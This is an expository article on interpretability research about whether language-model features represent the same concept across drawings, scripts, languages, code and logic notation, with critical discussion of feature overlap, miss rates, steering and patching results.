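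Lindsey and colleagues also compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features that fired on both versions by the number that fired on at least one. Overlap was low near the model's input and output and higher in between. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on different mixtures of languages, with nearly identical representations across languages and language-specific features in later layers.

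In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the feature overlap between a text and its translation increases with the text's length. To test whether longer texts simply give more features a chance to fire by accident, the researchers compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences overlapped less. Accidental firing would not produce this pattern, which suggests that the model needs context before it represents the two versions alike.

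One of the addition features that Lindsey and colleagues found also fires in ordinary documents. On "36+59", it represents the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It also fires just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the citation contains no written sum. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

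### An eye in SVG and in ASCII art

The eye feature from the first section comes from the most detailed study of this kind across text, markup and drawings. Three researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to draw smiley faces in SVG and in ASCII art, which forms pictures from keyboard characters. They removed every comment and description that might identify the face or its parts, then looked at which features fired in Claude Haiku 3.5. A simple face of this kind could be written as:

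```
<svg width="200" height="200">
  <circle r="80" cx="100" cy="100" fill="yellow"/>
  <circle r="8" cx="70" cy="80" fill="black"/>
  <circle r="8" cx="130" cy="80" fill="black"/>
  <path fill="none" stroke="black" d="M 65 120 Q 100 160 135 120"/>
</svg>
```

The large circle is the head, the two small ones are the eyes and the path is the mouth. The eye feature fires on the small circles in such a face and on the characters that stand for eyes in an ASCII face.

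These features fire with very little context. A circle for the head is enough in SVG, and a single underscore, a forehead made of slashes and two @ signs are enough in ASCII art. An @ on its own has no effect.

The context has to come first, however. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face in the code, the feature stopped firing, even though a complete yellow face followed. In a language model of this kind, the activation for a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so at that point in the file nothing distinguishes the eye from any other black dot.

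This test is less clear than it seems, because SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones. A yellow head drawn after the eyes would cover them, so the finished picture would show no eyes.

A dog that a person drew in SVG is a cleaner example. No nose feature fired in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the code placed the nose before the eyes, but one did when the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. The order shouldn't change the picture, since a dog's nose doesn't normally overlap its eyes. So even within SVG, the same picture can activate different features depending on how someone wrote the code.

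The features also fired on the wrong parts. In another drawing of a dog, the eye feature fired on the ears and nose, though most strongly on the eyes. A feature for mouths and lips responded most to the curve of the left jowl, which forms part of the mouth. When the researchers moved the curves of the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature fired most on the dog's red collar and kept firing on the bell. The collar was a rounded red rectangle, which could be a mouth in a different drawing, but its closeness to the eyes may also have mattered, and the researchers left the cause open.

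They compared these errors to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in clouds. For a monitor, the missed nose would be a missed detection and the collar would be a false alarm.

The researchers have not yet investigated how the model gets from coordinates to "eye". It may have learned the connection from labelled drawings, since people often write comments such as "left eye" beside a shape in SVG code. Removing the comments from the test files wouldn't undo that learning. This explanation would also fit the experiment by Doshi and colleagues, in which a probe transferred between two artificial languages once they had often appeared side by side in the training data.

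### Changing a drawing with features found in prose

The researchers then tested whether features could change what the model drew. They looked for features that fired on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats, and used them to steer a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not been trained as a chat assistant. The prompt contained the unlabelled code for a smiley and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model drew almost the same face, with the smile slightly lower.

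Subtracting a feature that promotes the word "smile" produced a frown in both SVG and ASCII art. Subtracting it at about half that strength made the mouth a straight line. Adding the corresponding feature for "cat" gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and adding one for "wrinkles" gave it wrinkles. The programmer Simon Willison also describes versions of the face that resemble a unicorn, an owl and a lion.

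In the code above, the mouth starts and ends at y = 120 and bends towards a point at y = 160. In SVG, y increases downwards, so this curve is a smile. Moving the point to 120 would make the mouth straight, and moving it to 80 would make a frown. The model had to write different numbers to turn the smile into a frown, even though the researchers had found the feature in English sentences and the prompt never mentioned a smile.

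This is better evidence than firing alone. With millions of features to search, researchers can easily find one that happens to fire on both a sentence and a drawing. A feature chosen from sentences is much less likely to change the right part of a drawing by accident.

For a given concept, features that promote an output word, which the researchers call motor features, were more effective for steering than perceptual features, which fire on the concept in the input. The "say smile" motor feature, for example, fires just before the mouth in the ASCII face, where the word "smile" might come next.

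Successful steering with one feature is therefore weak evidence that another feature detects the concept reliably. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar split among attention heads.

A newer method can measure the difference between detecting a concept and promoting it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) estimates a direction for every token in the vocabulary that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. These directions can reveal unstated content in several formats. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, they showed that the model recognised an image of a face and a bug in code.

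The researchers split the model's vectors for concepts into a part built from a few of these word directions and a remainder. The word part held only about 6–7% of the variance. In one experiment, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. When the researchers replaced the word part with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. Naming a sport favours directions tied to words, so the gap might be smaller for a task such as drawing a mouth. Even so, most of a concept's representation can lie outside the part that controls what the model reports.

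### How often the features miss

These demonstrations show that models have features common to prose, code and pictures. But the researchers mostly chose examples in which the feature fired, so the demonstrations don't measure how often a feature fails to fire when its concept appears in one of those formats.

Suppose a feature fires on every mention of an eye in prose but on only one in five eyes drawn in SVG. A researcher who tests it on five unrelated SVG eyes has a 67% chance of seeing it fire at least once ($1 - 0.8^5$), and a higher chance with several eye features to try. A monitor that relied on the same feature would miss 80% of the eyes in SVG.

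Templeton and colleagues checked about 1,000 activations of each of four features and found that strong firing almost always coincided with the concept. They acknowledged that it was harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that some features with clear meanings often fail to fire on their concept even when the format stays the same.

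Lindsey and colleagues describe their circuits as existence proofs from a biased sample, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The SVG study presents its results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Simple faces and animals may also be unusually favourable examples. *ASCIIEval* (2026), a test with more than 3,000 pieces of ASCII art, found that closed models exceeded 70% accuracy in certain categories and that performance varied with the length of the art. When a model can't recognise a drawing, we have little reason to expect the right feature to fire.

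The texts on which a feature fires most can also fail to show that it depends on format. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features that promoted similar words and had similar top examples, mostly code involving the colour green. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. But when the model had to give green's hex value, the code for a colour on a web page, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from `00FF00` (green) to `0000FF` (blue).

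Both features would probably have been labelled "green", and the researchers saw the difference between them only when they examined which later features each one affects. The first connected to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, while the second connected to features for writing hex codes.

The researchers repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the top examples, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the average from guessing. When it also saw the words that each feature promotes and the later features it affects, its score improved to 0.355, still far from reliable.

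## Matched sentences in different languages and scripts

To find out how often features miss their concept, researchers need pairs of inputs with the same meaning. A drawing and a sentence rarely match exactly. Translations come closer, and the same sentence in two scripts comes closest. Serbs write their language in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and fixed rules convert one into the other letter by letter, so that "вода" (water) becomes "voda". Software can therefore change a sentence's script without changing its language, wording or meaning.

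Karne built a dataset around this property. It starts from 300 sentences of news, travel advice and educational writing in FLORES+, a collection professionally translated into many languages. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin script. Each version also has a paraphrase, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers corrected the 4% of English ones and 29% of Serbian ones that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

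Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and used Google's published SAEs to record which features fired on the last token of each text. At a middle layer, an average of about 22 of the 16,384 features fired per text.

### How many features two versions have in common

Karne compared texts by Jaccard overlap, the measure that Lindsey and colleagues used for translated paragraphs. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features that fire on the two texts, the overlap is:

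$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose 15 features fire on each of two sentences, and 9 of them are the same. Then 15 + 15 − 9 = 21 features fire on at least one sentence, so the Jaccard overlap is 9/21, or 0.43. This is lower than the share most readers would have in mind, since each sentence shares 60% of its features with the other. For sets of equal size, an overlap of $J$ means that the two sets share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert Karne's averages over all 62 layers.

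| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard overlap | Share of each set in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All of these and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

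Switching scripts changed the features least, even though the model receives entirely different tokens. The same Serbian text also takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic, but the number of extra tokens explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences.

The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share no letters or vocabulary, so most of the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 must come from their meaning. Their overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. Overlap between the two Serbian scripts stayed high for longer and dropped sharply only near the output.

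These results support a shared direction for many features. They also partly support a shared threshold, because a feature that fires on both versions of a sentence has exceeded the same built-in cut-off in both.

The exact figures depend on the SAE. When Karne used a dictionary 16 times larger, every overlap fell, but their ranking stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs, the overlap between scripts averaged 0.48 instead of 0.73. The figure for language probably also overstates how much the model shares across languages in general, since Serbian and Russian are closely related.

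A smaller study from March 2026, Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts*, suggests that agreement between scripts increases with model size. It tested five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, on 30 short Serbian sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated partner. Overlap between the same sentence in the two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so in the smallest model, matching sentences overlapped only slightly more than unrelated ones.

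On average across the five models, changing the script altered the features less than paraphrasing did. This was clear only in models with at least 4 billion parameters, and in the smallest model changing the script had the larger effect.

The March study also paired each sentence in one script with its paraphrase in the other. These pairs had an overlap of 0.47, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Memorised pairs of identical sentences would not explain the higher overlap, because a sentence and its paraphrase are unlikely to have appeared side by side in the training data.

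### Accurate labels on features that miss Serbian

An auditor can't tell from the overlap between feature sets whether a particular feature is reliable. Karne therefore tested individual features and the labels that Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, displays for them.

For each sentence, Karne first found the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Such a feature probably responds to content, because the two texts have so little else in common. Karne then looked up each feature's label, written by Claude Sonnet, and dropped the third of features whose labels described something other than content, such as spelling or formatting. Finally, Karne checked whether each remaining feature also fired on the other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the proportion of feature–sentence pairs in which the feature did not fire.

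| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features that had fired on the English and Russian texts failed to fire on the English paraphrase about one time in 14 and on the Serbian Cyrillic text about one time in three. The miss rates for the two Serbian scripts were equal at layer 16 and diverged in later layers. For example, a layer 40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Some features did the opposite, such as one labeled "diseases and conditions" that fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in Cyrillic Serbian but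 not in Latin script.

The gap between English and Serbian is partly a result of how Karne chose the features. Every feature tested had already fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which favors rewordings in those two languages, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this bias because neither script was used in the selection. At layer 53, the Cyrillic miss rate was 1.35 times the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

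The test also reads only the last token, so it counts a miss if a feature fires on the Serbian word for "skier" but is no longer active at the end of the sentence. A monitor that reads every token might miss less than the table suggests.

Some of the missed sentences did not contain the labelled concept. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. The label described the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, so the label was too narrow for whatever the feature responds to. Without the same inspection of the hits, we can't tell how often features miss sentences that do contain their labelled concept. The difference between the scripts still needs an explanation, because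 a sentence contains or lacks the concept regardless of its script.

The label doesn't reflect any of this, because the labelling model works from the examples that activate the feature most strongly. These never include a Serbian sentence on which the feature should have fired but stayed at zero. "Olympic athletes" can therefore accurately describe every example the labelling model was given.

A better labelling model may not help. With labels from Gemini Flash Lite, a cheaper model, the ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was 1.36, almost the same as with Claude Sonnet. Karne suggests choosing the example texts from several languages, or flagging features that fire on one translation but not another, but has not tested either.

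### Does rarity in the training data explain the misses?

Karne's explanation is that features work worst on the forms that are rarest in a model's training data. In Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of pages, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate puts Serbian usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic, whereas the March study assumed the two were nearly equal. Averaged over the four layers, the miss rates rise as the forms get rarer: 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian in Latin script and 26.1% for Serbian in Cyrillic.

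This fits the theory of Doshi and colleagues, which predicts that rarer languages share less with the others. Models' test answers also support it. *TUMLU* (2025), a test of school subjects in Turkic languages, gave three models the same Crimean Tatar questions in Latin and Cyrillic script. All three did better in Latin script, and one of the largest multilingual text collections contains about 21 million words of Crimean Tatar in Latin script but 2 million in Cyrillic.

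Four points in the expected order are weak evidence, because other properties, such as the number of tokens per word, follow the same order. Gemma uses 1.24 tokens per word for English, 1.88 for Russian, 1.98 for Serbian in Latin script and 2.26 for Serbian in Cyrillic. Features may miss more often when words are split into more tokens. Karne's check on token counts doesn't rule this out, because it tested the overlap between whole sets of features, not how often labelled features miss. The two explanations are hard to separate because tokenizers usually split text into more tokens when it was rare in the data used to build them. Separating them would require training models on different mixtures of the two scripts with the same tokenizer.

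Larger models have lower miss rates in both scripts, but the rate falls proportionally less for Cyrillic than for Latin. With Gemini's labels, at the deepest layer tested in each model, the miss rate for Serbian in Cyrillic fell from 58% in Gemma-3-1B to 37% in the 12B model and 30% in the 27B model. For Serbian in Latin script, it fell from 49% to 28% and 22%. The ratio of the Cyrillic rate to the Latin rate therefore rose from 1.18 to 1.33 and 1.36. If this trend continued, a more capable model would have fewer misses overall, but they would still be concentrated in the rarer script.

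A miss may also occur because the feature's input has weakened below the cut-off, which would be attenuation in the geometric model. At layer 31, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its cut-off, so its input would have to weaken by 40% before it stopped firing. The 20–26% weakening that Sin and colleagues found in a smaller, older Gemma model would stop only those features that had cleared the cut-off by about a third or less. Attenuation therefore probably explains some of the misses, but not all.

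Karne also raises the possibility that a more general feature fires instead. The model might represent the Polish skier as an athlete in English and as a sportsperson, or a person in the news, in Serbian. If so, some of the content would still be in the activation, and a probe trained on Serbian text might recover it. Karne did not check which features fired in place of the missing ones. The label test also covers only Gemma 3 models and one directory of labels, whereas the overlap result has been repeated in Llama.

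### Romanised text and the features that mark a language

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about scripts. The researchers used software to convert sentences in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Urdu, into Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the features for a language in its own script and in Latin letters was typically below 0.3. The romanised text's overlap with English was close to zero, so the model had not simply switched to its English features. Even removing accents and other marks from the romanised text changed many of the features.

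The difference lies mostly in which features the two studies counted. Karne counted every feature that fired on a sentence. Verma and colleagues counted only features, and in a parallel analysis neurons, that are associated with particular languages. To find them, they measured how often each one fires in each language, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

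Here $p_k$ is the scaled rate for language $k$. With ten languages, a feature that fires equally often in all of them has an entropy of 2.3, and one that fires only in Hindi has an entropy of 0. Verma and colleagues kept the features with low entropy. An SAE feature also had to fire in at least 98% of the sentences in at least one language.

These rules exclude almost everything that Karne's result depends on. For example, a feature for Olympic athletes that works in every language has high entropy, and it would also fail the 98% rule because few sentences are about athletes. The remaining features are nearly always on when the model processes a certain kind of text. In the geometric model, they belong to the format part $m_f$, not the concept part. It is therefore not very surprising that features marking Hindi in its own script differ from those marking Hindi in Latin letters. Shuffling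 the words of each sentence preserved far more of these features than changing the script did, with an overlap of about 0.60 in the larger models. Shuffling destroys much of a sentence's meaning but keeps its script and vocabulary.

Both findings can be true of the same sentence. As a hypothetical example, suppose 22 features fire on a sentence, of which 3 mark its script and 19 represent its content. If changing the script replaces the 3 script features with 3 others and leaves the 19 content features unchanged, the overlap is 0 among script features but 19/25, or 0.76, among all active features.

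Some of the scripts are also more natural than others. Serbs use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but the conversion software follows formal rules that people mostly ignore when they type Hindi in Latin letters. For some languages, the conversion also loses information. For example, Chinese in Latin letters without tone marks merges many words that the characters keep apart, so the meaning is no longer fixed.

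Verma and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity can't be the explanation, because the larger models could translate romanised text into English. Their scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference, support this for some languages only:

| Translation into English by Llama-3-8B | From the native script | From romanised text |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
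| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Russian is a good case for the argument because the model handled the romanised text nearly as well as the original. It handled romanised Japanese and Urdu so poorly that any theory would predict separate features.

The choice of models seems to matter least. Verma and colleagues studied models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and found that the overlap rose from about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. But Karne found an overlap of 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model of the same size. Neither study applied the other's counting method to its own texts. That test would show how much of the gap comes from the features and how much from the artificial script.

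### Where the script enters

If script is mostly a format component added to shared content, it should be possible to change the script without changing the meaning. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Latin Substrate* with Hindi and Arabic, using the romanised forms that people actually write. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could barely tell a language's two scripts apart in the early layers but could do so almost perfectly in the later ones.

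The researchers then averaged the activations for each script and took the difference between the averages at every layer. Adding this difference while the model wrote its answer switched the answer's script but largely preserved its meaning. A difference computed only from Hindi and Arabic also turned answers in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai script into Latin letters in most cases.

A few attention heads strongly influenced which script the model wrote in. Gurgurov and colleagues copied the outputs of five late heads from a run on Hindi in its native script into a run on romanised Hindi, repeating this for every new token. The model switched to the native script on all 70 test prompts. Copying only the top three heads had almost no effect. The reverse switch, into Latin script, worked on 77% of prompts, but no small group of heads stood out as its source. The researchers take this to mean that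 Latin script is the model's default.

Verma and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion. While Llama-3.2-1B processed Hindi, they replaced the activations of neurons specific to the native script with those neurons' average activations for English, and the model often continued in fluent English. Doing the same to the neurons common to native and romanised Hindi raised the model's error in predicting the text by only about 5%. The division was less clear in Gemma-2-2B, where replacing the common neurons' activations more than doubled this error.

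These experiments concern the script a model writes in. Their results are consistent with the late drop in overlap between the two Serbian scripts, and they support treating script as an offset that researchers can add or remove. They don't explain why content features fail to activate on Cyrillic text more often than on Latin text, since a pure offset would leave the strength of the concept unchanged.

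### Features that recur without doing the same work

Counting shared features, as Karne did, doesn't show whether they affect the model's behaviour in the same way in each language. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this for translation. They searched Gemma 2 2B for SAE features that fire consistently just before a translation begins. They did this in four settings, including English to Chinese with instructions in English, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in Chinese. Twenty-two features appeared in all four.

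The researchers then doubled each feature's strength, or set it to zero, and scored the resulting translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. If a feature helps to start a translation, doubling it should raise the score and removing it should lower it. Only one of the 22 features did this in every setting. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered COMET by 0.5 to 5.9 points. It also improved translation in all 23 language combinations tested, including several without English. In Gemma 3 4B, the same search also found 22 recurring features, and again only one had consistent effects.

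That one feature in each model is strong evidence of a direction that does the same job across languages. The weak or inconsistent effects of the other 21 don't show that they are useless, since they may do a job unrelated to starting a translation, or the model may compensate when one is missing. But although all 22 fired in every setting, there is no causal evidence that these 21 are parts of a common translation mechanism.

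## The same reasoning in prose, code and formal notation

An English sentence and its Serbian translation are both statements built from nouns and verbs. A Python function or a line of logic differs from prose in more than vocabulary, so it is a harder test than translation of whether a model separates content from format. The test is also harder to build, because a function that carries out an inference isn't quite a statement of that inference.

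### Eighteen concepts in six forms

Yuan and Su chose 18 reasoning concepts, including greatest common divisors, set intersection, causal chains and mental rotation. They made three examples of each and used a program to write every example in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They then ran the 324 texts through five models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the last token's activation at every layer.

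One of the concepts is modus ponens, the rule that if P implies Q and P is true, then Q is true. The English example is an inference from rain to wet ground. The mathematical one is `P → Q, P ⊢ Q`, where `⊢` means "therefore". The Python one is `def modus_ponens(p, q): return q if p else None`.

Yuan and Su used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to find out whether concept or form organises the activations. RSA compares two tables of distances between every pair of texts. The first holds the distances between their activations, and the second holds the distances that a hypothesis predicts. If only the concept mattered, the predicted distance would be 0 for two texts that express the same concept and 1 for two that don't. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the two tables, so it is high when the pairs predicted to be close are among the closest.

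This analysis produced the correlations given in the first section, which were 0.10–0.20 for the concept at each model's best layer and 0.43–0.53 for form. Shuffling the labels 1,000 times never produced correlations this high, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

The raw scores exaggerate the gap, however, because neither can reach 1. If a proportion $p$ of the pairs has a predicted distance of 0, even a perfect arrangement scores only

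$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)} .$$

About 5% of the pairs share a concept, so the maximum score for concept is 0.39. About 16% share a form, so the maximum score for form is 0.64. The models reached 26–52% of the maximum for concept and 67–82% for form. Form still matters more, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

Yuan and Su trained classifiers to identify the concept in one form and tested them on another. Accuracy was lowest in GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest model (33%), and highest in Mistral-7B (60%). These figures are averages over all 15 pairs of forms, including three pairs of human languages, so they don't show how well a classifier trained on English works on Python. Some of the accuracy may also come from details that recur across forms, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem.

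Another measure, linear CKA, gave similar scores for pairs drawn from prose, code and mathematics (0.76–0.83 on average) and for pairs of human languages (0.75–0.87). But CKA ignores rotations, so it can't show that two forms share a direction. Each form also had only 54 texts, in spaces of at least 1,600 dimensions, and Gröger and colleagues found global measures misleading in similar conditions.

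### A subspace for concepts

Even if most of an activation reflects form, a small part might still represent the concept. To find that part, Yuan and Su averaged the 18 activations for each concept, across all forms and examples, so that differences between forms would largely cancel out. They then took the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. These directions span a ten-dimensional subspace of the models' 1,600 to 4,096 dimensions.

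Within this subspace, the RSA score for the concept rose to 0.32–0.37 (82–95% of the maximum). The score for form fell to 0.01–0.12, and the classifiers' accuracy rose to 53–72%.

Part of this improvement was inevitable, because Yuan and Su chose the directions using the concept labels of the same 324 texts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a method can partly separate even arbitrary groups. A fairer test leaves some concepts out when choosing the directions. With nine left out, the three models reported in detail scored 0.28–0.33 on those nine. That is 53–62% of the maximum for nine concepts (0.53), compared with 26–52% for the same models' full activations on all 18 concepts. The subspace therefore seems to strengthen the signal for new concepts too, but by much less.

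The classifiers' results on the missing concepts are harder to judge. Their accuracy was 29–36% with nine concepts missing and 38–45% with three. Yuan and Su compare these results with 5.6%, the chance level for 18 concepts. But if the classifiers had to choose only among the missing concepts, guessing would give 11% with nine and 33% with three, so with three they may have done little better than guessing.

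The subspaces of different models also resembled one another, with average correlations of at least 0.79. But Yuan and Su chose every subspace to separate the same 18 groups of texts, which makes high correlations more likely.

### Does the subspace carry the concept?

Yuan and Su tested the subspace by patching it from one form into another:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{tgt}} + B^{\top}B\,(h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{tgt}})$$

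Here $h_{\text{tgt}}$ is the activation for the target text, such as modus ponens in mathematical notation, and $h_{\text{src}}$ is the activation for the same concept in another form, such as English. The ten rows of $B$ are the ten directions. Multiplying by $B$ gives the difference between the two activations along each direction, and multiplying by $B^{\top}$ turns those ten numbers into a change to the target activation. The rest of the target activation is unchanged.

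A patch's score was the number of the model's ten most likely next tokens after the original target text that were still in the top ten after patching.

| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the target's top ten tokens that survived |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions with the most variance | 60–74% |
| Everything | 44–56% |

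This measure can't establish Yuan and Su's conclusion that the subspace is causally sufficient for reasoning across forms, because a patch scores well by leaving the output unchanged. A patch that did nothing would score 100%, and ten random directions scored close to that.

They answer that the concept directions, unlike random ones, carry information that the model uses. Removing the concept directions did change the model's output, but only slightly. The KL divergence (0 if the predictions stay the same) was 0.05–0.43, compared with 0.70–2.02 for removing five directions that represent form. Mistral-7B had the smallest change and the highest survival rate, while GPT-2 XL had the largest change and the lowest survival rate. Patching may therefore preserve the output mainly because the concept directions have little effect on it.

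A better test would patch in a different concept. If the ten directions carry the concept, patching them from an English text about set intersection into a mathematical text about modus ponens should move the output towards set intersection. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they replaced "small" with "hot".

None of the five reported 95% confidence intervals contains its own estimate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate is 0.943, but the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.90. The estimates and intervals probably summarise different data. The main results give 0.955 as the average for Mistral-7B, but an appendix describes the same number as the result for English into mathematics at the best layer. If the appendix is right, the main result covers only the easiest pair of forms and leaves out Python.

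### Is the divide between describing and doing?

When Yuan and Su replaced the entire activation, patching from English worked far better into mathematics than into Python. Their explanation is that English and mathematics are declarative and describe an inference, while Python is procedural and gives instructions for performing it.

The results for Chinese count against this explanation. A Chinese translation is as declarative as its English original, yet patching from English into Chinese preserved only 27–50% of the top tokens, compared with 65–73% for English into mathematics. The measure may instead depend on how similar the two texts' next tokens are. A Chinese text probably continues with Chinese characters, which an English activation makes less likely, whereas an English sentence and a line of mathematics might both continue with a line break.

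The Python example of modus ponens also differs from the English one in content. It defines a function without applying it, so it draws no conclusion. It also specifies what to return when `p` is false, a case the English text doesn't mention. A low score for Python could reflect these differences rather than the format.

The function's name creates the opposite problem, because a classifier could identify the concept from the words "modus ponens" alone, even if the model had not recognised the inference. The structured version gives a similar hint by citing the rule as "MP". If the other Python examples also name their concepts, the classifiers' results overstate how well the models recognise reasoning in code.

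### Fifteen descriptions of a logic circuit

The logic circuits that Yang and colleagues wrote in 15 encodings appear to be better matched. A program generated the 100 questions. Each circuit has 5 or 6 inputs, each 0 or 1, and 12 to 16 gates that combine them. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The question is how many of the circuit's outputs would change if one particular input flipped.

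| Encoding | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 100% | 100% |
| Nested lists in the style of Lisp | 93.75% | 92.5% |
| Natural language | 88.75% | 100% |
| Compact gate notation | 83.75% | 85.4% |
| Dataflow language | 45% | 85.4% |
| Matrix of connections | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Petri net | 13.75% | 20.8% |
| Signal trace | 12.5% | 20.4% |

At least two of the encodings that Yang and colleagues describe as strictly equivalent leave out information, as their own examples show. The signal trace records the values that enter and leave each gate, but not where those values come from. One line of the example shows a NOT gate turning 0 into 1. Three of the six inputs are 0, so a reader can't tell which of them feeds the gate, or whether the gate's output would change when a given input flips. Reasoning can't reliably recover the missing wiring, which probably explains why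 both models did so badly.

Compact gate notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR gates. A NOT gate is easy to recognise because it has only one input, but NAND and NOR look identical. For the inputs 1 and 0, NAND gives 1 and NOR gives 0.

At the other extreme, Boolean expressions partly simplify the circuit for the model. The example circuit has 16 gates, four of which affect neither output. The Boolean version omits those four and writes each output directly in terms of the inputs. It includes the phrase `IN_3 ∨ ¬IN_3` ("input 3 or not input 3"), which is always true, so a reader can easily see that flipping input 3 makes no difference there. In the version modelled on hardware descriptions, a reader has to combine two lines to see this.

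Missing information can't explain every low score. The Petri net version includes the gate types and the wiring, yet both models nearly always failed on it. Qwen3-32B also struggled with the dataflow version, which GPT-5-chat handled fairly well. So the format does affect how well a model reasons, but the gap between 100% and 12.5% overstates the effect.

### How much of the variance follows format?

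The same experiment produced one of the most striking figures on format-dependence. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues averaged Qwen3-32B's activations over all the tokens of each text. They then calculated how much of the variation between texts lies between formats:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \bar h_{f(i)} - \bar h \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the averaged activation for text $i$, $\bar h_{f(i)}$ is the average over all texts in the same format, and $\bar h$ is the average over all texts. At the final layer, $R$ was 96.8%. In a two-dimensional plot, the texts formed 15 separate clusters, one per format. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model never merges the formats, and that this explains why its accuracy varies so much.

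The choice of layer favours this result somewhat, because Doshi and colleagues' theory predicts that the last layers are specific to a format. But $R$ was also 95.0% at layer 32, halfway through the model, so using the final layer is not the main reason for the result.

Format already accounted for 97.8% of the variance at layer 0, before the model had done any processing. At that point, the average activation reflects little more than which tokens the text contains. Lisp has many brackets and natural language has many ordinary words, so their averages differ whether or not the model later represents both as the same circuit.

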